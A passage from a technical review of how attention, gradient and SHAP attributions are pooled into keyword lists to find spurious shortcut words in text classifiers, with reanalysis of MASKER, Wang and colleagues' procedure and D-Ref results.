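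Smaller choices can matter as much, such as how a method reduces a token's gradient to one score. The gradient has one number for each entry in the token's vector, and methods combine these numbers differently. For a gradient of (3, −3), the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 4.2. On tweets, Atanasova and colleagues found that input times gradient scored 55.5 with the mean, almost the same as random, and 37.0 with the norm. Two studies can therefore report opposite results for what appears to be the same method. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better engineering will not remove every conflict.

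Agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness either. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal state into thousands of features that are easier to interpret, and trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from those features. They then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient. To measure each feature's actual influence, they changed one feature at a time and recorded how far the language model's preference shifted between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

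In the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured size of the effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were close to zero or slightly negative. This gap may arise partly because the scores describe the small classifier, while the effects were measured in the language model itself. The experiment also concerns internal features, not words or attention weights. It still weakens Jain and Wallace's argument, which relies on the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out.

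A good score on a removal test can also be misleading. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) studied image classifiers using the insertion test, which resembles sufficiency because it restores the highest-ranked parts of an image first. They searched directly for rankings that maximised the test score, and the resulting maps outscored every other method but were fragmented and noisy. When they disabled the internal channels that had supported the original prediction, 79 to 82 percent of the score remained, so the selected pixels were mostly producing the right label through other channels. Ordinary attribution methods do not optimise the test so aggressively, but those that learn from deletions, such as LIME and AT2, come closer than attention or gradients.

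Most of these comparisons test scores one text at a time, whereas keyword lists are built from scores pooled over a corpus. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that pooling can lose information. Among the features active in a given sentence, that sentence's SHAP scores correlated weakly but positively with the direction of the measured effects (0.14 and 0.09 for their two classifiers), while scores averaged over many sentences correlated negatively (−0.31 and −0.44).

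## How attention scores become a list of keywords and suspected shortcuts

Researchers build a keyword list by pooling attention weights over a corpus, and different pooling rules can rank different words highest from the same weights. The list mixes genuine tokens with spurious ones, so researchers looking for shortcuts still have to separate the two.

### Adding up and averaging

MASKER and the procedure of Wang and colleagues both start from a fine-tuned BERT-type classifier and use its attention from the position that represents the whole text. Moon and colleagues score a token t by

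s(t) = Σ_x (1 / n_t,x) · Σ_i a_i / ‖a‖

The outer sum runs over the texts x that contain the token t, and the inner sum runs over the positions i where it occurs. Here a_i is the attention weight at position i, n_t,x is the number of times t occurs in x, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the text's squared weights. The rule averages a token's normalised attention within each text, then adds up these averages over all texts. Dividing by ‖a‖ partly offsets the lower weights that tokens tend to get in long texts. If attention is even, each token has a weight of 0.25 in a text of four tokens and 0.01 in a text of 100, but the normalised scores are 0.5 and 0.1.

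The rule adds up scores, so common words have an advantage. If "film" scores 0.02 in each of 10,000 reviews and "terrific" scores 0.5 in each of 100, their totals are 200 and 50. Moon and colleagues set the number of keywords at ten times the number of classes, which makes 20 for positive and negative reviews and 500 for reviews of 50 kinds of product. They take the words with the highest scores overall, because choosing an equal number for each class worked less well.

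Wang and colleagues use a longer procedure:

1. Take the last layer's attention from [CLS] to each token and average it over the heads. If BERT has split a word into pieces, add up the pieces' weights.
2. Multiply the result by the probability of the predicted class, and give it a minus sign if that class is "negative".
3. Average the signed scores of each token over the corpus to get ā_t.
4. Divide ā_t by the sum of all the vocabulary's averages, take the logarithm, and subtract a penalty for rarity:

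Î_t = log(ā_t / Σ ā) − λ / log(1 + c_t)

The token occurs c_t times in the corpus, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The signs are useful because the scores of a token that receives similar attention in positive and negative reviews largely cancel out. If a full stop has a weight of 0.12 in one review of each kind, and the classifier is 90 percent sure of both labels, the signed scores are 0.108 and −0.108. This should remove many attention sinks from the list if the two classes are about equally common. But a word such as "terrible", which occurs mostly in reviews the classifier labels negative, will have a negative average, which has no logarithm. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they handle such words. The tokens they list as most important for the film sentences in SST-2, such as "terrific", "impeccable" and "heartfelt", are all words of praise.

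Their paper also describes the averaging in two ways. The formula in the text divides every token's total by mn, where n is the number of texts and m is the length of a text. This divisor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change the ranking by total. The pseudocode divides each token's total by the number of times that token occurs. Suppose "good" scores 0.3 in each of three reviews and "Spielberg" scores 0.8 in one. The table shows how each rule ranks them. It uses natural logarithms and omits the division by Σ ā, which would shift both scores equally.

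| Rule | "good" | "Spielberg" | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 | 0.8 | good |
| Average over occurrences | 0.3 | 0.8 | Spielberg |
| Log of average, penalty with λ = 1 | −1.93 | −1.67 | Spielberg |
| Log of average, penalty with λ = 4 | −4.09 | −5.99 | good |

The penalty puts "good" back in first place once λ exceeds about 1.4. Wang and colleagues introduced it after noticing that rare tokens could get very high scores by accident. This often happens with averages and is much less likely with sums, so they probably averaged the scores, as in the pseudocode.

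In a large corpus, the order can depend on λ even within the range that Wang and colleagues tested, from 4 to 10. If "Spielberg" occurs 20 times and "good" 2,000 times, with the same averages as before, the name ranks higher until λ reaches about 5. Wang and colleagues describe their method as not very sensitive to λ, but the top 50 tokens at λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlap by only 56 percent (22 of the 50 change). A strong penalty also makes shortcuts harder to find, since directors' names are much rarer than words like "good". But a name that occurs 20 times in the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2 cannot reduce average accuracy much.

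The sum can give too much weight to words from short texts, where each token tends to receive a larger share of the attention. Suprem, Ferreira and Pu (2023), in *Continuously Reliable Detection of New-Normal Misinformation*, adapted MASKER's rule to false claims about COVID-19 by adding a factor that lowers the scores from short texts. They also grouped the training texts into clusters and took the top keyword from each one. A claim about 5G masts and a claim about the drug ivermectin may both belong to the class "false", but a classifier might depend on different keywords for each. Keywords from the larger misinformation campaign could dominate a single list for the whole corpus.

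### Comparison with other lists

Moon and colleagues compared their attention list with one from TF-IDF, a standard measure of how typical a word is of a document. They joined all the texts of each class into one long document and scored each token by

max_c tf(t, c) · log(C / C_t)

C is the number of classes, and C_t is the number of classes whose texts contain the token. The term tf(t, c) rises from 0.5 to 1 as the token becomes more frequent in class c. This score does not involve a classifier, so it cannot reflect which tokens a model uses.

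On Amazon reviews of 50 kinds of product, the top ten words by TF-IDF included "305" and "forerunner", while the top ten by attention included "watch" and "chips". Moon and colleagues call the TF-IDF words uninformative. "305" and "forerunner" probably come from the name of a running watch, the Forerunner 305. The TF-IDF formula strongly favors words that occur in few classes. A token that occurs in only one class scores at least 0.5 × log 50, or 1.96, even if it occurs only once. A token found in half of the classes scores at most log 2, or 0.69, no matter how often it occurs.

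With two classes, the TF-IDF formula becomes nearly useless. Any token that occurs in at least one positive and one negative review scores log(2/2), which is 0. "Good", "terrible" and "Spielberg" would probably all score 0 in a large corpus, and the top-ranked words would be those that happen to be missing from one class. TF-IDF is therefore a very weak baseline on sentiment tasks, and an attention list that beats it there may still be poor.

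In a more demanding comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced attention with integrated gradients and kept the later steps of their method. Annotators then judged which of the resulting tokens were true shortcuts. Precision at 50, the share of the top 50 tokens that the annotators confirmed, was 0.32 with attention and 0.34 with integrated gradients on SST-2. On Yelp reviews it was 0.56 and 0.60, so the methods differed by one token on SST-2 and two on Yelp. Attention did slightly better among the top ten, with four confirmed tokens against three on SST-2 and six against five on Yelp. The choice between the two methods therefore hardly matters in this procedure. Their original rankings may still differ, because the later steps remove many tokens from both lists.

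Moon and colleagues also used attention lists to compare classifiers. They trained an ordinary BERT and a MASKER version on food reviews, then listed the tokens that received the most attention in film reviews. Ordinary BERT's list included "moonlight", while the MASKER version's included "astonishing". They conclude that MASKER relies on more general sentiment words. However, the lists show only that the two classifiers attend to different words, which doesn't establish that their predictions depend on different words.

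### Sorting with a second dataset

Wang and colleagues separate words like "Spielberg" from words like "good" by comparing datasets. They run the same classifier on datasets A and B, compute Î_t for each, and rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. They subtract each token's score on B from its score on A. A large difference means the token matters much more on A, which makes it a suspected shortcut there.

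The word "delicious" shows the weakness of this test because it is a genuine signal but appears mostly in writing about food. The table gives invented scores for a classifier trained on restaurant reviews.

| Token | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews | Grocery reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| delicious | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| patio | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When the second dataset consists of film reviews, the difference is 0.72 for "delicious" and 0.75 for "patio", so both look like shortcuts. With grocery reviews, the differences are 0.02 and 0.80, so only "patio" does. But a more similar dataset is not always better. If film reviews were compared with DVD reviews, "Spielberg" might score highly on both and be mistaken for a genuine feature. The result depends on choosing a second domain that shares words of praise and criticism but not the shortcuts, which requires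 some idea of what the shortcuts are.

A word can also score low on the second dataset because it is rare there, and the rarity penalty lowers its score further. The comparison therefore measures differences in vocabulary as well as in what the classifier uses, and comparing word frequencies might produce much the same list. Wang and colleagues tested different values of λ and a different attribution method, but did not compare their lists with lists from word counts.

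Wang and colleagues describe training a classifier on SST-2, a set of film reviews, and running it on both SST-2 and Yelp to obtain the scores. The Yelp list includes "burgers", "patio" and "bartenders". These words received the classifier's attention in unfamiliar text, but they are not shortcuts in the sense of correlations learned from Yelp's training data, because the classifier was trained only on film reviews. The Amazon Kitchen list does not have this problem, because Wang and colleagues trained another classifier on 80,000 kitchen reviews and used electronics reviews for comparison.

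### Replacing words with synonyms

To clear words like "delicious" of suspicion, Wang and colleagues look up synonyms for each suspected token in two databases, WordNet and DBpedia, and in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. They replace the token with these synonyms in every sentence that contains it and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after. If the accuracy barely changes, they take the token off the list. They reason that a classifier should treat synonyms the same way if it responds to a word's meaning, but not if it has learned that particular word as a shortcut.

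Suppose the restaurant classifier is right about 97 percent of the sentences with "delicious" and 96 percent when "tasty" replaces it. The difference is small, so "delicious" comes off the list of suspected shortcuts. But if the only synonym were "scrumptious", which the classifier might hardly have seen in training, accuracy could fall to 85 percent and "delicious" would stay on the list, because the step works for "delicious" only if the classifier has also learned its synonyms.

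In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a customer complains that bread went stale in a container, and replacing "bread" with "loaf" changes the prediction from negative to positive. This suggests that the classifier gave "bread" too much weight, but the new sentence also contains the odd phrase "keep loaf I made fresh", which could itself affect the prediction. In another example, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" changes the prediction from positive to negative. These are different products, so the test sometimes replaces a word with a related one rather than a synonym.

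The step can also miss real shortcuts. If another name replaced "Spielberg" in "Spielberg is a good director", the classifier would probably still predict "positive", because "good" remains. If most sentences that mention Spielberg contain other clues, replacing the name will barely change accuracy, even if the name raises the probability of "positive" every time. Comparing probabilities instead of accuracies would catch more of these shortcuts.

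### What the precision figures measure

The table gives precision at 50 after each step.

| Dataset | Attention list | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, comparing datasets raised the number of confirmed shortcuts among the top 50 only from one to two, and the synonym step raised it to 16. That makes sense if most of the words on the list were genuine ones typical of film reviews, such as "heartfelt", which comparing datasets cannot remove. On Amazon Kitchen, 39 of the top 50 were confirmed shortcuts before any sorting, including kitchen words and brand names such as "utensils", "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

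Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, made the judgements. Three annotators saw each token in a sample of five sentences. They were asked "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence" and gave the answer that held for most of the sentences. A "no" counted as a confirmed shortcut. The annotators agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72. For 25 tokens, Wang and colleagues also showed them every sentence containing the token, and 84 percent of the judgements stayed the same.

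However, the question does not mention the classifier. "Tuesday" does not determine the sentiment of a review, so the annotators would presumably confirm it as a shortcut whether or not any model used it. The same is true of most words, and 50 random nouns from kitchen reviews might well reach a precision close to 1.00. Without a comparison with random words, the rise in precision shows only that the later steps remove sentiment words, not that the remaining words influence predictions. The low starting precision on SST-2 counts in favor of attention, since the annotators judged that 49 of the 50 tokens with the most attention did determine the sentiment.

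Judging words one at a time also hides the phrases they come from. The confirmed shortcuts for Yelp include "watering", which probably comes from "mouth-watering", a clear expression of praise. They also include "tastes", although phrases like "tastes wonderful" and "tastes like cardboard" need the verb to connect the judgement to the food.

Wang and colleagues ran a better test on Pruthi and colleagues' biographies of surgeons and other physicians, where gendered words are a known shortcut. Six of the method's top ten tokens were on the list of 12 gendered words, including "ms.", "she" and "he". The other four were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". The top 50 contained nine of the 12. Random selection from a vocabulary of thousands would almost never find so many. However, the test covers only a strong shortcut in a classifier whose attention nobody had manipulated. Pruthi and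 colleagues' attention penalty would probably have removed the gendered words from the method's top tokens.

### Detecting shortcuts without attention

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found suspected shortcuts by comparing each word's vector before and after fine-tuning, without using attention weights or a second dataset. Before RoBERTa was fine-tuned, the nearest neighbours of "spielberg" were similar-looking names and word fragments, such as "spiegel" and "goldberg". After fine-tuning on SST-2, where 92 percent of the texts with the name were positive, its neighbours included words of praise such as "exquisite" and "remarkable".

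To score a word, they take its 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest after. They feed each neighbour to a classifier as if it were a complete text. The score is the average difference between the old and new neighbours in the predicted probability of "positive". A word like "excellent" should score low because its neighbours are positive from the start.

Chew and colleagues checked the score on a planted shortcut. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on these reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 in both cases. In this test, they judged the neighbours with a reference classifier trained on unfiltered data. No such classifier was available for natural shortcuts, so they used the one that might itself be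 biased.

On SST-2, annotators confirmed 53 percent of the top 50 tokens as shortcuts, compared with the 32 percent that Wang and colleagues reported. The figures come from separate groups of annotators, so they are only roughly comparable, but the result makes it hard to argue that finding shortcuts requires attention weights. The confirmed tokens included "not", which is surprising because a classifier that ignores "not" will misread "not good".

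### Can a single word be spurious?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) would count every word as spurious, including "not" and "good". They argue in *Competency Problems* that no single word should carry information about the label by itself in a task that requires understanding language. "Amazing" can occur in a sarcastic review or after a negation, so a competent reader would not decide from that word alone. In a two-class dataset that met their standard, exactly half of the texts containing any given word would be positive. Any other proportion would be an artefact of how people chose or wrote the texts.

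They concede that "amazing" is a useful clue for classifying actual film reviews. Their objection applies when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Getting good accuracy on restaurant reviews is closer to the first aim, so it would be a mistake to hide every word that correlates with the label.

Their statistical test is useful for either aim. If a word occurs n times and a share p of those texts has a particular label, while p₀ is the share expected by chance, then

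z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Suppose a director's name appears in 12 texts, 92 percent of them positive, and a common word appears in 2,000 texts, 60 percent of them positive. With p₀ = 0.5, z is 2.9 for the name and 8.9 for the common word. Ranking by percentage would put the name first, just as averaging attention did for "Spielberg". The test corrects for rarity without a hand-chosen coefficient like λ. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the strict correction that Gardner and colleagues use puts the threshold at a z of about 5, so the name would not qualify.

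The test uses only the data, so Gardner and colleagues checked separately whether models had learned the correlations. They gave classifiers single-word inputs. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, words with high z values raised the predicted probability of the associated class by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than words with low values. On RTE, another dataset for the same task, the difference was only 2.2 points. Many of the high-scoring words were very common and only slightly correlated with a class, such as "for", "to" and "there", so people looking for suspicious words would probably overlook them.

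*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) argues that correlations between words and labels should not all be treated alike. It cites causal research, which has generally called a correlation spurious only if no direct causal link explains it. By that definition, "Spielberg" is spuriously correlated with positive reviews and "amazing" is not, even if both words occur equally often in them.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines the difference with two probabilities. Both concern the correct label, which is the one a careful reader would assign, rather than the classifier's prediction.

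- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced this one.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label in question.

"Spielberg" has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, since changing the director's name does not turn praise into criticism. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. "Not" has a high probability of necessity in a sentence like "The differential will not grow", where the meaning depends on it, but a low probability of sufficiency, because adding "not" to a text does not reliably produce any particular label. They call it a necessary feature and argue that many features that researchers describe as spurious are of this kind.

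Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. If adding "terrible" to 100 positive reviews made 70 of them negative, its spuriousness for the negative label would be 0.3. If adding "not" made 30 of them negative, its spuriousness would be 0.7. They admit that this definition may be too strict, because context can change any word's effect, which makes every feature spurious to some degree. In practice, they suggest treating features with low values as not spurious. Their definition is therefore close to Gardner and colleagues' position, but it still distinguishes degrees of spuriousness, which a keyword list needs.

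The two probabilities also explain how annotators could confirm "not" as a shortcut. A person asked whether "not" determines the sentiment of a sentence will probably say no, because the word is not sufficient, but the question doesn't test whether it is necessary. A list based only on such answers puts "not" in the same group as "Spielberg", even though masking "not" can reverse the meaning of a review and masking the name leaves it intact.

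"Delicious" fits neither of their two groups well. Adding it to a lukewarm restaurant review would often make the review positive, so its probability of sufficiency is fairly high. In "The pasta was delicious", it is also necessary, because replacing it with "cold" changes the label. Neither judgement depends on how often the word occurs in film reviews. Comparing datasets does not distinguish a word that does not affect the label from one that people rarely use in the other domain, but the definitions of Joshi and colleagues do.

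The drawback is that estimating the probabilities is laborious, because it means altering many texts and finding the correct label for each new version. A masked language model can propose the replacement words, but people still have to judge the results. Even a name can be necessary in some contexts. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a review that says a film was on a similar level to "Titanic", where only the comparison conveys the reviewer's judgement.

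Testing whether a classifier relies too much on a necessary feature is harder still. Researchers can test reliance on "Spielberg" by swapping the name and checking that the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should change the prediction, so they have to keep the word and alter the rest of the text, which may introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with word overlap between two sentences, which can mislead a classifier into predicting that one follows from the other. When overlap was high but the second sentence did not follow from the first, RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6 percent of ordinary test examples and 56.2 percent of examples from HANS, a set built to expose the shortcut. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

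### Keyphrases are not a classifier's reasons

Other research uses attention to extract keywords for a different goal, which is to find the phrases that best capture a document's main themes, for example to index a scientific article. *Attention Expansion* (Martínez-Cruz, López-López and Portela, 2026) compares this task, called keyphrase extraction, to an extreme form of summarising. The phrases describe the document, so whether they are correct doesn't depend on any classifier.

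*AttentionRank* (Ding and Luo, 2021) combines two measures from a pre-trained language model to score candidate phrases. Attention within a sentence is used to estimate a phrase's importance there, and attention between the phrase and the document's sentences is used to estimate its relevance to the whole document. *SAMRank* (Kang and Shin, 2023) showed that attention maps from BERT or GPT-2 are enough to extract keywords without comparing phrase and document vectors. It did better than most methods that compare these vectors, on both short and long documents.

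As in other uses of attention, the choice of heads and layers matters. *Attention-Seeker* (Lopez Zapata, Tang and Shimada, 2024) scores a large language model's attention maps for each document, which avoids selecting the best ones by hand. The most useful maps came mainly from layers 9 to 15 of 32, with a few from the first and last layers. In research on search engines, *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) uses attention from a query to documents as a sign of relevance, and also selects heads separately for each query because the useful ones can differ.

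Not all recent work with "attention" in its title treats the weights as scores. Martínez-Cruz and colleagues use an attention layer to add information from distant parts of a long document to each token's vector. A trained tagger then uses these vectors, rather than the attention weights, to mark where keyphrases begin and continue.

Success at keyphrase extraction is weak evidence that attention reveals shortcuts. Keyphrases are judged by how well they capture a document's topics, not by their role in any prediction. For a review that calls Spielberg's latest science-fiction film dull, good keyphrases would include the director and the genre, while a good sentiment classifier should rely on "dull" and perhaps ignore the director and genre.

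The same contrast may help explain the Amazon Kitchen list. Fine-tuning starts from a pre-trained model, and some of its heads may keep attending to topic words whether or not those words help classify sentiment. Averaging over all heads would then put "utensils" and "thermometer" near the top even if they had little effect on the predicted sentiment. Leave-one-out scores would show whether removing these words changes the prediction.

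## What happens to out-of-domain accuracy when selected tokens are masked or penalised

A list of suspected shortcuts can be useful even if many of its words are wrong, and a perfect list may achieve nothing if the classifier switches to another shortcut. To test whether a list helps, researchers have to change how a classifier is trained and then measure its accuracy on a dataset from another source. In the main experiments of this kind, average accuracy on new domains rose by between half a point and almost five points, but it is harder to tell whether the particular words the researchers selected caused the gains.

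### MASKER's two losses

MASKER adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. Both use a fixed set of keywords. For positive and negative reviews, these are the 20 tokens with the highest attention scores.

The first term asks the model to rebuild missing keywords. MASKER hides each keyword in a review with a probability of one half, and the model has to guess the hidden words from the rest of the text, as BERT does in pre-training. If "Spielberg" and "good" are both keywords, the model might see "Spielberg is a … director" and have to propose "good". The loss is

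L_rebuild = −Σ log p(k_i | masked review)

where the sum covers the hidden keywords k_i. Reviews without keywords add nothing to it. A model that can infer a keyword from its surroundings has to represent those surroundings, which should make it less dependent on the keyword itself.

The second term hides the context instead. Each word that is not a keyword disappears with a probability of 0.9, which might leave only "Spielberg … good". The classifier should now be unsure, so the loss measures how far its predicted probabilities f_c are from an even split over the C classes:

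L_unsure = Σ_c (1/C) · log((1/C) / f_c)

With two classes, the penalty is 0 when the classifier splits its probability evenly, 0.51 when it gives one class 90 percent and 1.61 when it gives one class 99 percent. The penalty is the same whether the confidence comes from "Spielberg" or "good", even though the word "good" alone is a sound reason to lean towards "positive".

For the tests in new domains, Moon and colleagues minimised

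L = L_class + 0.001 · L_rebuild + 0.0001 · L_unsure

These weights are very small. The penalty is 0.00016 when a classifier is 99 percent confident about a review with almost no context, while the ordinary classification loss is 0.105 for a correct prediction made with 90 percent confidence. The extra terms probably have most influence late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero.

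Moon and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which hides keywords and trains the classifier to predict the original label without them. They report that it did worse than reconstructing the keywords, but give no figures.

### The reported gains

In their main test, Moon and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three review datasets (IMDB and SST-2 for films, Amazon for food) and tested it on the other two, giving six train-test pairs. With both losses, BERT's average accuracy on the new domains rose from 82.8 to 87.5 percent, while its accuracy on the original domains hardly changed. Two BERT variants also improved on the new domains, RoBERTa by an average of about 2.5 points and ALBERT by about 5.6.

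About three quarters of BERT's gain came from the classifier trained on food reviews. Its accuracy rose from 67.6 to 80.0 percent on SST-2 and from 77.3 to 85.6 percent on IMDB. The classifiers trained on film reviews gained only 0.7 to 2.7 points.

Results on other tasks were also mostly positive. But when RoBERTa was trained on news headlines to judge how similar two sentences are, MASKER lowered its correlation with human ratings from 93.3 to 90.3 percent on one new type of text and from 75.5 to 70.9 percent on another.

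### Attention keywords against random words

Moon and colleagues also ran each loss separately with random words in place of the attention keywords. They conclude that attention keywords perform better than random ones, but their figures for new domains don't clearly support this. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five training runs.

| Trained on → tested on | Ordinary BERT | Rebuild, random | Rebuild, attention | Unsure, random | Unsure, attention | Both, attention |
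|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB → SST-2 | 85.9 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 1.5 | 87.5 ± 1.5 | 86.8 ± 1.8 | 87.7 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 1.3 |
| IMDB → food | 92.9 ± 2.5 | 90.5 ± 1.3 | 92.0 ± 3.0 | 90.3 ± 1.3 | 90.4 ± 0.4 | 93.6 ± 2.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 85.7 ± 0.6 | 86.6 ± 0.9 | 87.8 ± 1.3 | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 84.9 ± 2.5 | 88.4 ± 0.4 |
| SST-2 → food | 87.6 ± 1.1 | 78.0 ± 0.9 | 90.1 ± 2.7 | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 87.2 ± 1.0 | 89.2 ± 0.4 |
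| Food → SST-2 | 67.6 ± 5.3 | 78.8 ± 1.2 | 75.6 ± 4.0 | 79.5 ± 0.5 | 75.8 ± 1.8 | 80.0 ± 1.5 |
| Food → IMDB | 77.3 ± 2.1 | 84.6 ± 1.6 | 79.3 ± 5.1 | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 82.1 ± 2.4 | 85.6 ± 0.3 |
| Average | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 84.7 | 87.5 |

When the only training loss was for reconstructing keywords, out-of-domain accuracy was 1.1 points higher on average with keywords chosen by attention than with random words. When the only loss was for keeping predictions uncertain without context, it was 1.0 points higher with random words. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.6 and 0.4 points, so the evidence for random words under the second loss is somewhat stronger than the evidence for attention under the first.

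Under the first loss, attention keywords also beat random words only because of one pair of datasets. On the transfer from SST-2 to food reviews, the model that rebuilt random words scored 78.0 percent, almost ten points below ordinary BERT. Without that pair, random words lead by 1.1 points. Batch size may explain the low score, because Moon and colleagues used batches of only 4 texts for this model and 16 or 32 for their others. But the model that rebuilt TF-IDF keywords, which had the larger batches, scored only 80.0 percent on the same pair.

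Random words did best on the two transfers from food reviews, where MASKER's gains were also largest. They beat attention keywords there by 2.5 to 5.2 points under either loss. With random words, the model trained only to make uncertain predictions came within a point of the full method on both transfers.

Attention keywords with both losses had the best average, 87.5 percent, but Moon and colleagues did not report a run that combined both losses with random words. Adding the first loss to the second raised the average for attention keywords by 2.8 points. The same gain would bring random words to 88.5 percent, above the full method. This is a guess, since the two losses may combine less well with random words, but without that run the result cannot show that attention chose better words.

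Some of the improvement over ordinary BERT may come from other changes in training. MASKER models trained for six to eight passes over the data and ordinary BERT for three or four, both until convergence. MASKER also halved the learning rate for the embedding layers and gave each class its own yes-or-no output instead of a shared softmax. BERT with these separate outputs and no extra loss averaged 81.3 percent. Adding the second loss with randomly chosen words raised this to 85.7, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 6.2 for the full method over the same baseline.

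The published figures may also contain an error. Moon and colleagues report how far each model's accuracy dropped from its own domain to the new one. Adding that drop to the out-of-domain accuracy gives one of the TF-IDF versions 98.9 percent on SST-2, compared with 92.5 percent for ordinary BERT. That improvement is suspiciously large for a method meant to preserve accuracy on SST-2.

*HiddenCut* (2021), a data augmentation method by Jiaao Chen and colleagues, also compared selection rules. According to Wang and colleagues, it found that attention scores outperform other explanation techniques "in regularizing redundant information". This supports using attention to choose what to hide during training. However, redundant information is not necessarily a shortcut, since a second word of praise in a review is redundant but still reliable.

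### A clearer result for out-of-distribution detection

Attention keywords did better at a different task, recognising texts that belong to none of the training classes. Moon and colleagues trained on a quarter of the 50 product categories in their Amazon data and treated reviews from the other categories as outsiders. They measured detection with the AUROC, the chance that a text from a known class receives a higher confidence score than an outsider. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent.

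BERT with separate outputs scored 80.6 percent. Adding the first loss, which trains the model to rebuild selected words, gave 80.5 percent with random words and 83.3 percent with keywords chosen by attention. The second loss gave 81.5 percent with random words and 82.6 percent with attention keywords. Using both losses with attention keywords gave 85.5 percent. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.8 points, so the advantage of attention keywords over random words is fairly clear for the first loss.

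Both genuine and spurious keywords matter directly for this task, because the classifier should lower its confidence when a keyword appears in the wrong context. Lower confidence alone does not correct any labels in a new domain.

### Masking words that people had confirmed

Selecting tokens had a better chance of working in Wang and colleagues' experiment, because they sorted their keywords and asked annotators to confirm the shortcuts before masking them. They masked the confirmed words in the training data (and retrained the classifier), in the test data, or in both. The table gives percentage accuracy on film sentences (SST-2), kitchen reviews and electronics reviews.

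| Trained on → tested on | No masking | Test only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → kitchen | 87.43 | 87.50 | 87.72 | 87.76 |
| SST-2 → electronics | 84.30 | 83.96 | 84.13 | 83.74 |
| Kitchen → SST-2 | 71.45 | 71.56 | 72.82 | 72.82 |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22 | 98.07 | 98.60 | 98.62 |
| Electronics → SST-2 | 73.05 | 72.94 | 74.08 | 74.08 |
| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79 | 98.77 | 98.79 | 98.80 |
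| Average | 85.54 | 85.47 | 86.02 | 85.97 |

Masking during training changed accuracy by between −0.17 and +1.37 points, with an average gain of 0.48. Masking only at test time lowered average accuracy by 0.07 points. This small effect is unsurprising, since confirmed kitchen shortcuts such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex" rarely occur in film reviews. In the transfers from kitchen and electronics reviews to film reviews, adding test-time masking to training-time masking made no difference.

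Most of the gain came from those two transfers, at 1.37 and 1.03 points. They also had the most room for improvement, because the unmasked classifiers were wrong on more than a quarter of the film sentences. Accuracy between kitchen and electronics reviews was already above 98 percent, so masking could hardly help there.

Wang and colleagues did not report the variation between training runs. Fine-tuned classifiers can vary considerably in a new domain, with standard deviations of up to 5.3 points in the MASKER experiment, so an average gain of half a point could arise by chance. They also did not mask randomly chosen words as a control. The classifiers trained on SST-2, whose list contained the fewest confirmed shortcuts, gained almost nothing on average, while the one trained on kitchen reviews gained 0.9 points. This could be because kitchen reviews contain more harmful shortcuts, or because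 masking more words of any kind improves transfer.

### Finding harmful words through errors

Masking a shortcut helps only if the word misleads the classifier in the new domain. In work on hate speech, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, therefore looked for words that cause errors in the target domain. Their method, D-Ref, needs about 1,000 labelled texts from that domain and repeats four steps during training:

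1. After each pass over the training data, an attribution method scores every token. D-Ref averages the scores over the source corpus and lists the 500 tokens most associated with each predicted class, leaving out rare tokens and common function words.
2. The classifier labels the target texts. In each text, D-Ref takes the 10 to 40 percent of tokens with the highest scores.
3. D-Ref collects high-scoring tokens from harmless texts that the classifier called hateful. It drops any that also score highly in texts the classifier correctly called hateful, and keeps the rest only if they are on the source list for hate. It treats missed hate speech in the same way, using the list for harmless text.
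4. In the next pass, D-Ref either masks these tokens or penalises their attribution scores.

The penalty adds λ Σ φ(t)² to the classification loss, where φ(t) is the score of a suspected token t. A score of 0.4 adds four times as much to the loss as a score of 0.2. The word stays in the input, but training pushes its influence towards zero.

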